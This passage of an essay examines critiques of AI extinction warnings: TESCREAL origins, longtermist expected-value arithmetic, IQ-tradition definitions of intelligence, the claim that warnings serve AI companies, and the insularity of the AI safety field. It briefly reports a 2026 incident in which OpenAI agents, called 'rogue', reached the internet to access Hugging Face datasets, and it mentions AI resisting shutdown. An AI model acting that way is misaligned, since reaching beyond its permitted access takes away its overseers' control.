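The testing argument is probably the most useful part of the paper, and it doesn't depend on eugenics or on Huxley's writing about transcendence. But it overstates the difference between general and narrow systems. Companies can test a general model for particular dangers, such as whether it helps novices make biological weapons, although passing such tests doesn't show that the model is safe in every use. A narrow purpose doesn't guarantee safety either. Urbina and colleagues took a system built to design medicines and used it to design chemical weapons.

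### The longtermist sum

Gebru and Torres direct some of their strongest criticism at longtermism, because it can make almost any present harm look small. The argument comes from Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. If people spread through space, the future could contain vastly more people than are alive today. Bostrom calculated that colonising the local supercluster of galaxies one second sooner would allow more than 10^29 additional human lives. But he concluded that someone who wants to maximise the number of worthwhile lives should mainly try to reduce existential risk, not speed up colonisation, because extinction would lose the whole future while delay would lose only a little of it.

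A small sum shows how this works. Suppose the future could hold a million billion people (10^15), and a donor has two options:

- A health charity would certainly save 1,000 people this year.
- A research project would reduce the chance of extinction by one in a billion (10^-9). Its expected benefit is 10^15 × 10^-9 = 10^6, or one million lives.

By this reckoning the research is a thousand times better, even though it will almost certainly achieve nothing. Bostrom has also estimated that the accessible universe could support 10^58 digital people, which raises the expected benefit of the research to 10^49 lives. A donor who thought there was one chance in a billion billion billion (10^-27) that Bostrom's figure was right would still calculate an expected benefit of 10^22 lives. The future population is so large that it outweighs nearly any doubt about the probability.

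Torres argues that this reasoning permits people to neglect or harm those alive now, because after an AI catastrophe longtermists would most mourn "the nonbirth of trillions and trillions of future people". The philosopher Alice Crary also regards longtermism as a toxic ideology.

Longtermists have two good replies. The first is that many of them also find the sum disturbing. Philosophers call the general problem "Pascal's mugging", after a thought experiment in which a mugger promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of getting it seems to justify handing over your wallet. Brennan says that philosophers in these movements usually treat the conclusion as a paradox to escape, and that donors in practice split their money between present and future people. But donors who split their money are not following the sum, and Brennan admits that people struggle to say on what principle they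 stop following it.

The second reply is that hardly anyone who works on AI safety relies on tiny probabilities, because they think the danger is likely enough and near enough to matter for people alive today. Longtermist calculations may matter little in the wider industry as well. Mindplex's *Against Contractionism* reports, from its writer's own experience, that they do not guide the daily decisions of people in Silicon Valley. That is one person's impression, and a founder's or funder's philosophy could still affect what everyone else works on.

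### Where AI's definitions of intelligence come from

Critics have found work from the IQ tradition cited in the footnotes of AI papers. In 1994 the political scientist Charles Murray and the psychologist Richard Herrnstein published *The Bell Curve*, which argued that IQ largely determines success in life and that genes may explain part of the gap in average scores between Black and white Americans. During the controversy that followed, 52 researchers signed "Mainstream Science on Intelligence", a statement in the Wall Street Journal that defended IQ testing and reported differences in average IQ between racial groups. It also defined intelligence as a very general mental capability, a definition that some AI researchers found useful.

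Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter cited the statement in their survey *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) and again in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which also cites *The Bell Curve*. Legg suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" and later co-founded DeepMind. In 2023, Microsoft researchers took a working definition from the statement for *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a preprint about OpenAI's model GPT-4, but dropped it from a later version.

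How much this matters depends on what the researchers did with the source. Legg and Hutter gathered many experts' definitions and looked for what they had in common. They had already arrived at a definition of their own in *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (2005): "an agent’s general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned it into a formula:

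Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment it might face, such as a maze or a game of chess. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K is the length of the shortest computer program that describes the environment, so each additional bit of program halves the environment's weight. The formula adds up the weighted rewards over every environment a computer could simulate. An agent scores highly if it does well in many environments, especially simple ones.

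Nothing in the formula refers to IQ tests, heredity or race, so the citation alone doesn't discredit it. It does keep one assumption of the IQ tradition, that a single number can rank minds, but people can dispute that without mentioning eugenics. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses, to justify giving simple environments more weight. Without a good reason for the weights, the ranking is partly arbitrary. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that talk of AGI has drawn the field into controversy instead of giving researchers a shared goal.

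These are serious problems for a company that claims to measure its progress towards general intelligence. They weaken the warning about extinction less, because that warning doesn't depend on describing a machine's abilities with a single number.

### Bostrom's email

The most embarrassing evidence is a message Bostrom sent to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996, when he was a 23-year-old graduate student at the London School of Economics. He wrote that Black people are more stupid than white people, offered the sentence as an example of the blunt speech he admired, and said he thought it was true. He went on to use a racial slur. Torres found the message many years later and describes the discovery in Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*.

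Bostrom published an apology in January 2023 that repudiated the email. Many readers found it incomplete because it left to others the question of whether genes contribute to differences in cognitive ability between groups. A reader could take this as reluctance to judge a subject outside his expertise, or as a sign that he hadn't entirely changed his mind.

An email Bostrom wrote at 23 is poor evidence about a movement with thousands of members, most of whom joined long afterwards. His published work is more relevant. His 2002 paper on existential risks lists "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children than intelligent ones, alongside nuclear war and hostile superintelligence. Bostrom did not think it a serious danger and noted that IQ scores had been rising, but the worry comes directly from first-wave eugenics. *Superintelligence* also discusses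 selecting embryos for intelligence. So Gebru and Torres are right that eugenic ideas, in their voluntary form, appear in the literature that made existential risk an academic subject. The chapters of *Superintelligence* on how an AI might acquire the wrong goals do not depend on those ideas.

### Brennan's reply

Brennan grants that the acronym names something real. Yudkowsky thinks AGI will kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people who delay AI are responsible for deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are nothing special, that the future will soon become very strange and that intelligent beings descended from humanity should settle the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would strike a medieval peasant as very similar because both believe in elections and equality before the law.

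Brennan accuses Torres of treating anyone who accepts one of the seven ideas as a believer in all of them, which is like inferring a Republican's tax policy from a belief in elections. Some effective altruists worry about AI but reject transhumanism. Others work on preventing pandemics and give a fifth of their salary to buy malaria nets. Because the label covers these people as well as Andreessen, it can't be used to predict whether someone wants to ban superintelligence or build it by next year.

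Other parts of Brennan's essay are less persuasive. Brennan first says that the real disagreement between Torres and longtermists is about facts, such as how likely AI is to cause extinction, but later says that it is "entirely and exclusively" about what utopia should look like. The first claim is much closer to the truth. Brennan also spends many paragraphs on Torres's hostility to economic growth and technology, which has no bearing on where the AGI companies came from. The essay contains almost nothing about eugenics and doesn't answer Gebru's point about testing.

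### Left-wing transhumanism

James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the neuroscientist Eli Sennesh object from the left. Their essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* accuses Gebru and Torres of arguing by guilt by association and defends a socialist and democratic tradition of wanting technology to free people from disease, drudgery and early death. In 2025 they repeated the argument on the Bungacast podcast, in the episode *Are we living in fast times*, which discussed the limits of "bourgeois futurism" and an alternative to it.

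The history supports them on the main point. *Cosmos-politanism*, a study of transhumanist political thought since the interwar period, finds socialist versions as well as liberal ones. In 2002, Hughes urged transhumanists to abandon their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and support government action to make new technologies safe and distribute them fairly. Gleiberman reads this appeal as rebranding, and Hughes did argue that the change would win public support, but politicians often make that argument for policies they believe in.

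An idea with left-wing origins can also have eugenic ones, however. Many socialists of the early twentieth century supported eugenics, including H. G. Wells, whom Globaia names among the eugenicists who described their project in utopian terms. Hughes and Sennesh show that wanting to improve human beings does not commit anyone to libertarian politics or to rule by billionaires, but they can't show that this wish has no history in eugenics.

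### How much the history explains

The TESCREAL account works best as a history of how the AGI companies began. In 2010, when Hassabis was looking for money, a machine as intelligent as a person was an odd thing to invest in, and people who already believed in the singularity were more likely than most to fund it. The account explains less about the race since then, because investors now had a commercial reason to invest, whatever they thought about posthumans. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI grew to a reported $10 billion in 2023, after ChatGPT had gained 100 million users in two months.

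It may also explain why people who think AI could kill everyone keep building it, a question that Coxon's resignation raised. Somebody who expects either paradise or extinction, and who trusts their own company more than its rivals, has a reason to continue. But so does somebody who enjoys the work and the salary, or who assumes that competitors will build it anyway. We can't determine which of these motives was decisive by tracing a founder's friends and donors.

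This lineage is weak evidence about whether superintelligence would be dangerous. Rejecting the warning because of who first gave it would be a genetic fallacy, and critics of AI safety also draw on earlier traditions. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces Gebru and Torres's language about millenarian cults to Christian theological disputes of the early and mid-twentieth century. Even if that is correct, it does not weaken Gebru and Torres's argument about testing.

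## The charge that extinction warnings serve the companies that issue them

Critics can ask who gains from the idea of superintelligence now, regardless of its origins. The fullest critique of this kind is James O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), an essay in Noema magazine. O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues that talk of extinction brings AI companies money and authority while governments neglect the harm done by the companies' existing products.

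This is a functional critique in Geuss's sense, so it doesn't require the warnings to be false. But O'Sullivan does regard superintelligence as speculative, and the essay would be much less persuasive without that premise, because it would be odd to object to people discussing a real and imminent threat to their lives.

### The reluctant guardian

Sam Altman warns that AGI could be extremely dangerous and also says that OpenAI must build it. O'Sullivan thinks the two statements support each other, because they present the executives as humanity's "reluctant guardians", who need a lot of money and few restrictions to build AGI before a less careful rival does. In PBS's *Doom Trolling* (2026), Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, similarly complains that AI companies talk like virologists watching COVID-19 spread, when they are making products to sell.

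Only some warnings help a company in this way. An executive who says "this is dangerous and we know how to handle it" makes the company look indispensable, but Hubinger's admission that nobody yet has a plan to align superintelligence makes companies trying to build it look reckless. If Yudkowsky is right that nobody should build superintelligence, those companies have no role.

O'Sullivan adds that safety teams give their employers moral cover. When a company's own researchers publish papers about preventing human extinction, ordinary regulation of its business begins to look trivial.

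O'Sullivan's main evidence that the guardianship is hollow comes from November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman over a lack of candour. Employees threatened to leave en masse. Microsoft, which had invested billions but had no formal control over the board, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. O'Sullivan concludes that the company's purpose was always profit. The episode shows that the board could not restrain a chief executive whom the staff and the main investor wanted to keep, but it is much weaker evidence of what anyone believed. People who fear superintelligence can also cite it as a reason not to leave superintelligence to companies.

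### Inevitability

O'Sullivan accuses the industry of a "manufacture of inevitability". Once people accept that AGI is coming whatever anyone does, they stop asking whether companies should build it and ask only how to prepare. O'Sullivan finds this assumption even in the field's vocabulary, since calling alignment the central problem takes for granted that somebody will build a superhuman AI that needs aligning.

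Forecasts have a similar effect. Since the middle of the twentieth century, researchers have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades. O'Sullivan thinks a date five to 20 years away is convenient because it is close enough to justify enormous investment but too distant for anyone to hold the forecaster to account. The forecast may also be partly self-fulfilling. Investors put money into large language models because AGI seems near, researchers follow the money, and other kinds of AI get less funding and fewer researchers.

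The AI Now Institute, an American research group, made a similar case in 2025, when it described AGI as "the argument to end all other arguments". One of its examples is Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate by saying that people aren't organised to solve climate change and AGI has a better chance. The institute points out that people selling earlier technical fixes had to explain how they would work, whereas nobody has to explain how AGI will solve a problem, because the machine is supposed to be clever enough to work that out. The institute also cites the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, on which the Reagan administration spent $1 billion, partly out of anxiety about Japan. The initiative failed even by its own standards.

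The critics are right that AGI isn't inevitable. But an executive who says "if we don't build it, somebody else will" may be describing the company's position accurately. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, for example, OpenAI and Google would carry on. The claim isn't true of governments acting together, because they could stop all the companies at once, and a legislator who repeats it is giving up that power.

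Extinction warnings fit this part of the charge less well than cheerful predictions do. A frightening enough warning makes people reconsider whether anyone should build AGI, and within about two days of Coxon's resignation, Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. The AI Now Institute reasonably answers that fear can also speed up a race. Americans who believe that AI is supremely powerful and dangerous may want to keep it from China more than they want to do without it.

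### How a warning could raise a valuation

Investors usually value a company by the profits they expect from it. O'Sullivan argues that the prospect of building "humanity's last invention" exempts AI companies from this standard. By some estimates OpenAI was worth $500 billion when the essay appeared, although it had not shown that it could support itself. A simple expected-value calculation can justify such a price. For example, a 1% chance of owning a technology worth $50 trillion would be worth $500 billion, even if the company lost money every year until then. The longtermist calculation about future people likewise treats a large enough prize as making up for a small probability.

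O'Connell argued in The Irish Times that warnings of extinction show investors how large the payoff might be. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, agree and describe the alarm as an inverted moral panic. In the moral panics that the sociologist Stanley Cohen described, newspapers and officials exaggerate the threat from a marginal group. With AI, the people raising the alarm make and sell the product they warn about. Bender and Hanna (2025), in *The AI Con*, add that such talk makes engineers look almost "godlike". Newport told PBS that it may also help companies recruit, because many of the best engineers in San Francisco already think this way.

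However, a product's danger is different from its commercial value. Dangerous products attract bans, lawsuits and nervous customers, and a company can advertise how powerful its AI is by promising to cure cancer, without mentioning extinction. Critics therefore have to show that extinction warnings add commercial value beyond what such promises already bring. *'Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst'*, an extract from Bender and Hanna's book, reports that venture investors put $41.5 billion into generative AI companies in 2023, but that total doesn't show how much of the money came because of fear.

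The same extract wrongly lists the investor Marc Andreessen among those who believe that badly made AGI could end humanity. Fortune (2023) reported that in June 2023 Andreessen called the position of people who fear extinction "non-scientific" and urged everyone to build AI as fast as possible. The error matters because Andreessen attacked the warnings even though he had as much to gain from high valuations as almost anyone.

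*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls the superintelligence thesis a speculative hypothesis amplified by a speculative financial bubble. There may well be a bubble, but that would not settle whether the technology is powerful. Investors overpaid for internet companies in the 1990s, and the internet still changed most industries.

### Rules for machines that do not exist yet

O'Sullivan also thinks that fear of extinction makes governments regulate the wrong systems. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned discrimination and labour, but its strictest requirements applied to developers of very large models, who had to share technical information with the government. Britain set up a Frontier AI Taskforce, now part of the AI Security Institute, to study extreme risks. If O'Sullivan is right, companies benefit because they can welcome rules for systems they might build one day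 while they keep selling their existing products. In Prospect, Ball quotes Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who warns that regulation built around a "future fantasy" loses sight of "where the real power lies".

Luccioni and LaCroix suggest that licences and compliance costs may also keep out smaller rivals, depending on how governments design them. Biden's order, for example, applied its reporting duties only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so it spared small developers and burdened the largest ones. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act has a section on the risks of the most capable models, but O'Sullivan concedes that the Act also tries to regulate present harms. These examples show that governments paid attention to future systems, but not that companies wanted this or gained from it. The companies' lobbying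 would be better evidence of that.

Luccioni and LaCroix make a more unusual argument about liability. In July 2026, AI agents developed by OpenAI got onto the internet to examine datasets held by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Luccioni and LaCroix think that calling the agents "rogue" presented a failure of OpenAI's security as a quirk of the machine. That would be a risky defence in court, because a company that has spent years warning that AI might escape control can hardly claim that it could not have foreseen such an incident.

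### Who counts as an expert

In late 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer opened a forum on AI by asking everyone for their "p(doom)", the probability that machines will kill us all, and their "p(hope)". The answers on doom ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna, who describe the meeting, object to the question itself. An expert on what AI does to people may have nothing to contribute when a senator asks for a probability of doom. Such an expert would know about cases like that of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his two young daughters in January 2020 because a face-recognition search had wrongly matched his driving-licence photo to footage of a theft. Schumer did include critics, since civil rights groups were in the room, but he opened with a question outside their subject.

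Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, has made a similar complaint about whom reporters listen to. She organised protests at Google against its military work and left in 2019. When Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google four years later, the press treated his warning as a revelation, though women such as Timnit Gebru had raised concerns about AI long before. Hinton told CNN that Gebru's concerns were less "existentially serious" than his own. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, Whittaker replied that present harms seem less than existential only to someone rich enough to escape them. Ball noticed the same deference in September 2026. Prospect quotes the presenter of the BBC's Newsnight as beginning a response with "Wow" after Hinton said that Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% was "not unreasonable".

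The AI Now Institute also worries about ordinary workplaces. Nurses have demanded a say in how hospitals use AI, and parents have fought face recognition in classrooms. If people accept that AGI is about to transform all work, they will defer to engineers about nursing and give nurses no say in the change.

Much of this is fair. People who know how to train a neural network have no special knowledge of hospitals, and whether society wants machines that could replace most workers isn't a technical question. O'Sullivan notes that citizens can debate transport policy without understanding engines. But part of the dispute over extinction is technical. A nurse can explain what a hospital's software does to patients but probably can't judge whether a future system would resist being switched off. Insiders who are listened to don't always help their employers. Coxon used the attention to accuse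 two of these employers of gambling with everyone's lives.

### Crary's objection to longtermism

Alice Crary argues that extinction warnings suit rich companies because of how longtermists reason about morality. Longtermists judge an action by how much wellbeing it produces, now and in the far future. Crary (2023), in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, objects that this reasoning takes existing economic institutions for granted. The method works best for separate projects with countable results, such as a vaccination programme. It works badly for injustices in how a society distributes wealth and power, because recognising those requires knowing their history. Longtermists are therefore less likely to ask how a billionaire made a fortune than where the next million of it would do the most good.

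Crary's most detailed example is climate change. Toby Ord and William MacAskill, the philosophers who did most to popularise longtermism, discuss clean energy, geoengineering and international agreements to cut emissions. Governments could pursue all three measures without changing the economic system. MacAskill writes that companies like Shell need to go out of business, but the remedy he proposes is donating to effective non-profits.

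Crary thinks this explains why the movement appeals to rich donors, who can see themselves as saviours of humanity instead of beneficiaries of an unjust system. *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* (Crary, 2026) applies the argument to the AI companies. If AGI is the most important philanthropic project in history, the people building it can treat pollution and the exploitation of workers as minor harms. Elon Musk has said of his businesses, "They are philanthropy."

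Effective altruists reply that nothing in their method prevents them from assessing both vaccines and social movements. Crary answers that people who reason in the abstract can't see what those movements are protesting. This seems too strong, since an effective altruist could read the history of a trade union and estimate how its strikes affected wages. But nobody can confidently estimate the effects of replacing an economic system, so donors who prefer measurable results will tend not to fund efforts to replace it.

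The charge that longtermists give AI companies cover is harder to apply to the whole movement. Crary reports that the Future of Life Institute, a longtermist organisation, received $14 million from Musk and $650 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. But the institute also published the 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to pause their largest experiments, which counts against the charge. Crary could reply that the same few people would still own the technology after a pause.

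### Deception, sincere belief and selection

Critics often blend three explanations of why the warnings and the companies' interests coincide. The case of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helps separate them. Tallinn has warned that the race to build AGI could kill everyone on Earth. In 2021 he led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic and contributed $25 million himself, according to Salon (2024).

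One explanation is deliberate deception. For this to be true of Tallinn, he would have to doubt the danger privately and exaggerate it to make his investment more valuable, and the investment alone doesn't prove that. Bender and Hanna lean towards this explanation in general when they call the language of p(doom) "a ruse". So does O'Sullivan, who thinks stories about superintelligence do "very intentional political work".

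Tallinn may instead believe what he says and have wanted a more careful company in the race. He would then profit from the belief without holding it for that reason. Several critics think most of the industry is sincere. Ball suggests in *Prospect* that its leaders have promoted the myth of their own genius so successfully that they now believe it. Whittaker told *Fast Company* that people talking about conscious machines are like children who tell ghost stories until everybody is terrified. Whittaker (2026), in *Open Source*, allows for "some honest misunderstanding" among executives who are afraid to look ignorant by questioning fantastical claims about AI. Newport argued on PBS that the industry's leaders were talking as people do in Silicon Valley, without realising how it would sound elsewhere. He thought an industry that had terrified the whole country was probably not following a clever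 strategy.

The remaining explanation is selection, which requires no bad faith. Suppose 100 researchers have a range of honest opinions about AI, and rich donors give grants to the ten whose opinions they like. Those ten hire students, publish papers and advise ministers. Twenty years later their opinions dominate the field, although nobody has said anything they didn't believe. Company leaders may emerge in a similar way. Someone who thinks nobody should build superintelligence won't start a company to build it, but someone who thinks it will be deadly unless careful people build it first might. Investors can choose only among the founders who come to them.

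O'Sullivan alleges intent, but he also argues that the idea of superintelligence spreads because a rich movement has given it "money and access to power", and that young researchers choose their subjects accordingly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. The spending gave AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government a supply of staff who already took that risk seriously.

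Selection is the hardest explanation to refute. Coxon's lack of equity is evidence against deception, but selection doesn't require people to own shares. The fear is older than the companies, but that isn't evidence against selection either, because donors can only choose among ideas that already exist. Selection also provides the mechanism that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the stronger kind of functional critique needs.

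A theory that survives so much evidence still needs positive support. Critics would have to show that donors favoured the fear of extinction because it suited them, rather than because they found the arguments convincing. The donors gave hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade, a small fraction of the $41.5 billion that generative AI companies raised from venture investors in 2023 alone. These amounts suggest that investors have mainly rewarded people who build AI, whatever those people think about extinction. The donors also had limited success with the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists working on AI safety, found that people ranked existential risk last among possible worries about AI.

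### What each version predicts

The three explanations lead to different expectations about how companies behave.

| Version | What to expect if it is true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Executives sound less worried in private than in public. They warn more when fear brings in money and less when it threatens sales. | Private messages that express the same fear, or costly precautions that outsiders would never have noticed |
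| Sincere belief | Executives say the same things in private and in public, and accept some real costs for safety. | Warnings that fade whenever they become expensive |
| Selection | Most people mean what they say, but those who want to stop leave or fail to raise money. The warnings that remain are compatible with growth. | Investors who reward people for calling for a halt |

Newport told PBS that AI executives spent months predicting the end of white-collar work, then retreated in the spring of 2026, around the time OpenAI and Anthropic began talking to bankers about selling shares to the public. By Newport's account, Altman said he was glad to have been wrong about jobs. The change looks tailored to investors, though Newport also says the companies then talked more about AI that improves itself and escapes human control, an odd choice if they had just learned that fear was bad for business.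 They may have believed these warnings, or they may have thought investors dislike hearing about mass unemployment but don't mind hearing about superintelligence.

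## The charge that a narrow social group has mistaken its own fears for humanity's

Critics also ask who was afraid of superintelligence in the first place, since donors and investors can only select among opinions that somebody already holds. Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, gave the best-known answer in a 2016 New York Times article, "Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem". In a passage quoted by Boing Boing, Crawford wrote that the loudest voices on the subject were "affluent white men", and that for them the biggest threat was perhaps "the rise of an artificially intelligent apex predator". People who already faced discrimination had more immediate worries, because courts, employers and police forces were using biased software on them. Later that year, in *There is a blind spot in AI research*, Crawford and Calo (2016) added that fear of AI's future was distracting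 researchers from the risks of systems already in use.

Part of this charge is a complaint about neglected harms, which could be right whether or not superintelligence is dangerous. The rest is a guess about motive, that rich white men have few people above them and so can most easily imagine losing to a superior machine. Crawford hedged this guess with "perhaps". It can be tested, at least roughly, because if it is right, affluent white men in general should fear extinction from AI more than other people do.

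### Standpoint theory

Crawford's complaint resembles standpoint theory, which feminist philosophers such as Nancy Hartsock and Sandra Harding developed in the 1970s and 1980s. They took from Marx the idea that people at the bottom of a society can see things about it that people at the top miss. For example, someone who uses a wheelchair soon learns which of a city's stations have no lift, while a commuter who takes the stairs can use the same stations for years without noticing.

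Standpoint theorists claim that social position affects what people notice and which questions occur to them. A commuter may never have wondered whether a station has a lift, but can check once somebody mentions it, and the answer doesn't depend on who is asking. Harding rejected the much stronger claim that position decides what is true. Most standpoint theorists also don't think that insight comes automatically with membership of a group. They think people have to work it out by reflecting on their situation, usually together.

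This gives Crawford good reason to expect that a field full of affluent white men will overlook some harms. Few of them will ever be jailed because of a faulty face-recognition match, so fewer of them will think to study face recognition. It is a much weaker reason to discount their fear of superintelligence, because nobody of any background has lived with one. If anything, people whose ancestors faced better-armed invaders may find it easier than the invaders' descendants to imagine losing to a more capable opponent.

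### Who works in the field

The AI safety field is small and concentrated in the San Francisco Bay Area and London. Its researchers often live with, work with and date one another, and many have close friends at the AI companies, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. For example, METR, a non-profit that tests the most advanced models, grew out of the Alignment Research Center, and its founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies. Paul Christiano, the former OpenAI researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, now heads safety at the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving, one of the field's main funders. These ties don't imply that anyone has acted improperly, but regulators, testers and donors who socialise together are less likely to expose one another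 to unfamiliar views.

The billionaires Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, set up Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until recently. Cremer and Kemp (2021) calculated in *Democratising Risk* that by December 2021 it had made $196 million in grants on risks from AI, not all of which were existential. Transformer counts more than $205 million from Coefficient Giving since January 2024 for groups working on "transformative AI". Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so the publication had a reason to be less critical than it was.

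The field also seems to be mostly male and mostly white. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says that women are scarce, especially in technical jobs, and describes the crowd at a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 as "mostly men, very earnest, and nearly all white". The crowd was a couple of hundred people at most, and protesters aren't necessarily typical of researchers.

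There are better figures for LessWrong, the rationalist forum where many alignment researchers discuss their work. *From paperclips to bombs* reports that 56.5% of its members work in computing and 67.1% are atheists. It also reports an average IQ of 134, but only a quarter of respondents gave a score, and people with low scores have little reason to volunteer them. The most telling figure is probably that 63.9% accept consequentialism, the view that only an action's results make it right or wrong, compared with 23.6% in a survey of philosophers that Cremer and Kemp cite.

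AI safety is mostly male, but men are also a large majority in the rest of AI research. Yann LeCun and Marc Andreessen, who dismiss the danger, are rich white men too. The ethics, shared donors and close friendships of people in AI safety are much more unusual than the field's sex ratio, and are more likely to explain their beliefs.

### Whose idea of catastrophe?

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp were working on existential risk at Oxford and Cambridge when they wrote *Democratising Risk*. They call the study of global catastrophes vital, but they object to the "techno-utopian approach", their name for the outlook on which Bostrom and others founded the field. This approach combines transhumanism, a strong form of longtermism, and total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of wellbeing.

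Cremer and Kemp's best example is Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which includes any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest control over nature that anyone could feasibly achieve. By this definition, if people lived fairly and sustainably for the next billion years without major new technology, that would be an existential catastrophe, in the same category as a nuclear war that killed everyone. Cremer and Kemp are surely right that many people would find this odd.

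Cremer and Kemp have weaker evidence on how few people share the outlook. A 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association drew 760 responses, 90% of them from men, and the median age was in the early thirties. They admit that nobody knows how many people outside the association would accept its ideas. They also accept that an unrepresentative view can be correct, but they think it is reckless to rely on a single view when moral philosophers disagree so much. In the book version, Cremer and Kemp (2024) add that this view is undemocratic and suits elites who themselves contribute to existential risk.

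These critics would separate research on how a catastrophe might happen from research on why extinction would be bad, and would let ordinary citizens deliberate about what to do. The main argument for extinction risk from AI holds up quite well when the two are separated, because its steps concern goals, resources and control. The longtermist calculation does not hold up, because it depends on assumptions about posthumans and total wellbeing.

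Longtermists can reply that moral communities specialise in different work. Utilitarians may be over-represented in research on extinction, but people with other values run most of the world's hospitals, courts and parliaments. That reply was more convincing when researchers in the field only wrote papers. By 2021 their ideas had entered reports by the UN Secretary-General, and a minority's view of the worst possible outcome matters more once governments start to act on it.

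According to Cremer, some senior scholars tried to stop the paper's publication, largely because they feared it would offend donors. Several grant-makers then said publicly that they would not hold such criticism against anyone. They may well have meant it, but researchers who still expect to lose a grant will keep quiet, and then nobody can tell how much of the field's agreement is real.

### How newcomers learn the ideas

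Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, most of them at Princeton, studied how the field passes on its beliefs. Their paper came out in 2024 in the same special issue of *First Monday* as Gebru and Torres's. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed said the study grew out of wanting to see how money from Sam Bankman-Fried's new foundation, the FTX Future Fund, would affect a community it was funding in 2022. Ahmed had known that community as a graduate student at Berkeley, where its members were tightly clustered and slightly outside the mainstream.

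The study was ethnographic, which means that the researchers observed how the group behaves instead of testing its claims. They call it an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. According to the summary by Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, they looked at four places where the community sustains itself:

- Web forums and career advice. The website 80,000 Hours ranks problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are, and lists jobs that might help, including jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic.
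- Forecasting. Members put dates and probabilities on events such as the arrival of AGI, which can make a guess look like a measurement.
- Research papers. Members often post these on forums without peer review, and others build on them very quickly.
- Prize competitions. A funder pays for the best answers to a question it has chosen, so outsiders who want the money have to start from the funder's question.

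In Overthink's *Episode 101*, a podcast interview, Ahmed said the recruits tend to come from computer science, engineering, statistics, mathematics and physics, with some from philosophy. They read the same few books by Bostrom, Ord and MacAskill. Students form campus groups, go on to fellowships and boot camps, and may end up earning $400,000 a year working on alignment at Anthropic. Ahmed found most of those interviewed very earnest. People wearing effective altruist merchandise sometimes said they weren't effective altruists and just liked the community.

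Their influence now extends beyond the forums. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the special issue, told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist non-profits spend $10 million a year on fellowships in the US Congress. A legislator's office may therefore get its advice on AI from someone the same donors trained.

The study is only weak evidence against the beliefs themselves, though. Young cardiologists also share textbooks, funders, conferences and friends, and that is no reason to doubt that heart disease is real. But cardiologists find out when they are wrong, because their patients die. Researchers who study a machine that doesn't exist yet get much less feedback of this kind, so they need more criticism from people who disagree with them. Ahmed complains that leading figures in AI safety never have to discuss what society stands to lose if they are mistaken. Some of them will soon have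 to, because they expect utopia or disaster within three to five years, and Ahmed wonders what they will say when that time is up.

### Complaints from sympathisers

People who share the fear of superintelligence make many of the same complaints. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked 17 AI safety experts about the community's biggest mistakes. The chief complaints were overly theoretical arguments and insularity, according to *Transformer*. One of the 17, Daniel Filan of METR, said that if people who were extremely worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might think something had gone wrong.

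David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked AI safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine-learning venues. Some said everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Others didn't know how to write such papers, or were too busy. There are respectable reasons to skip peer review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in AI. The rest of machine learning has also largely moved to unreviewed preprints, and some overworked reviewers now pass the job to ChatGPT. But the need for speed doesn't excuse researchers who skip these venues because they already work with everyone they want to talk to.

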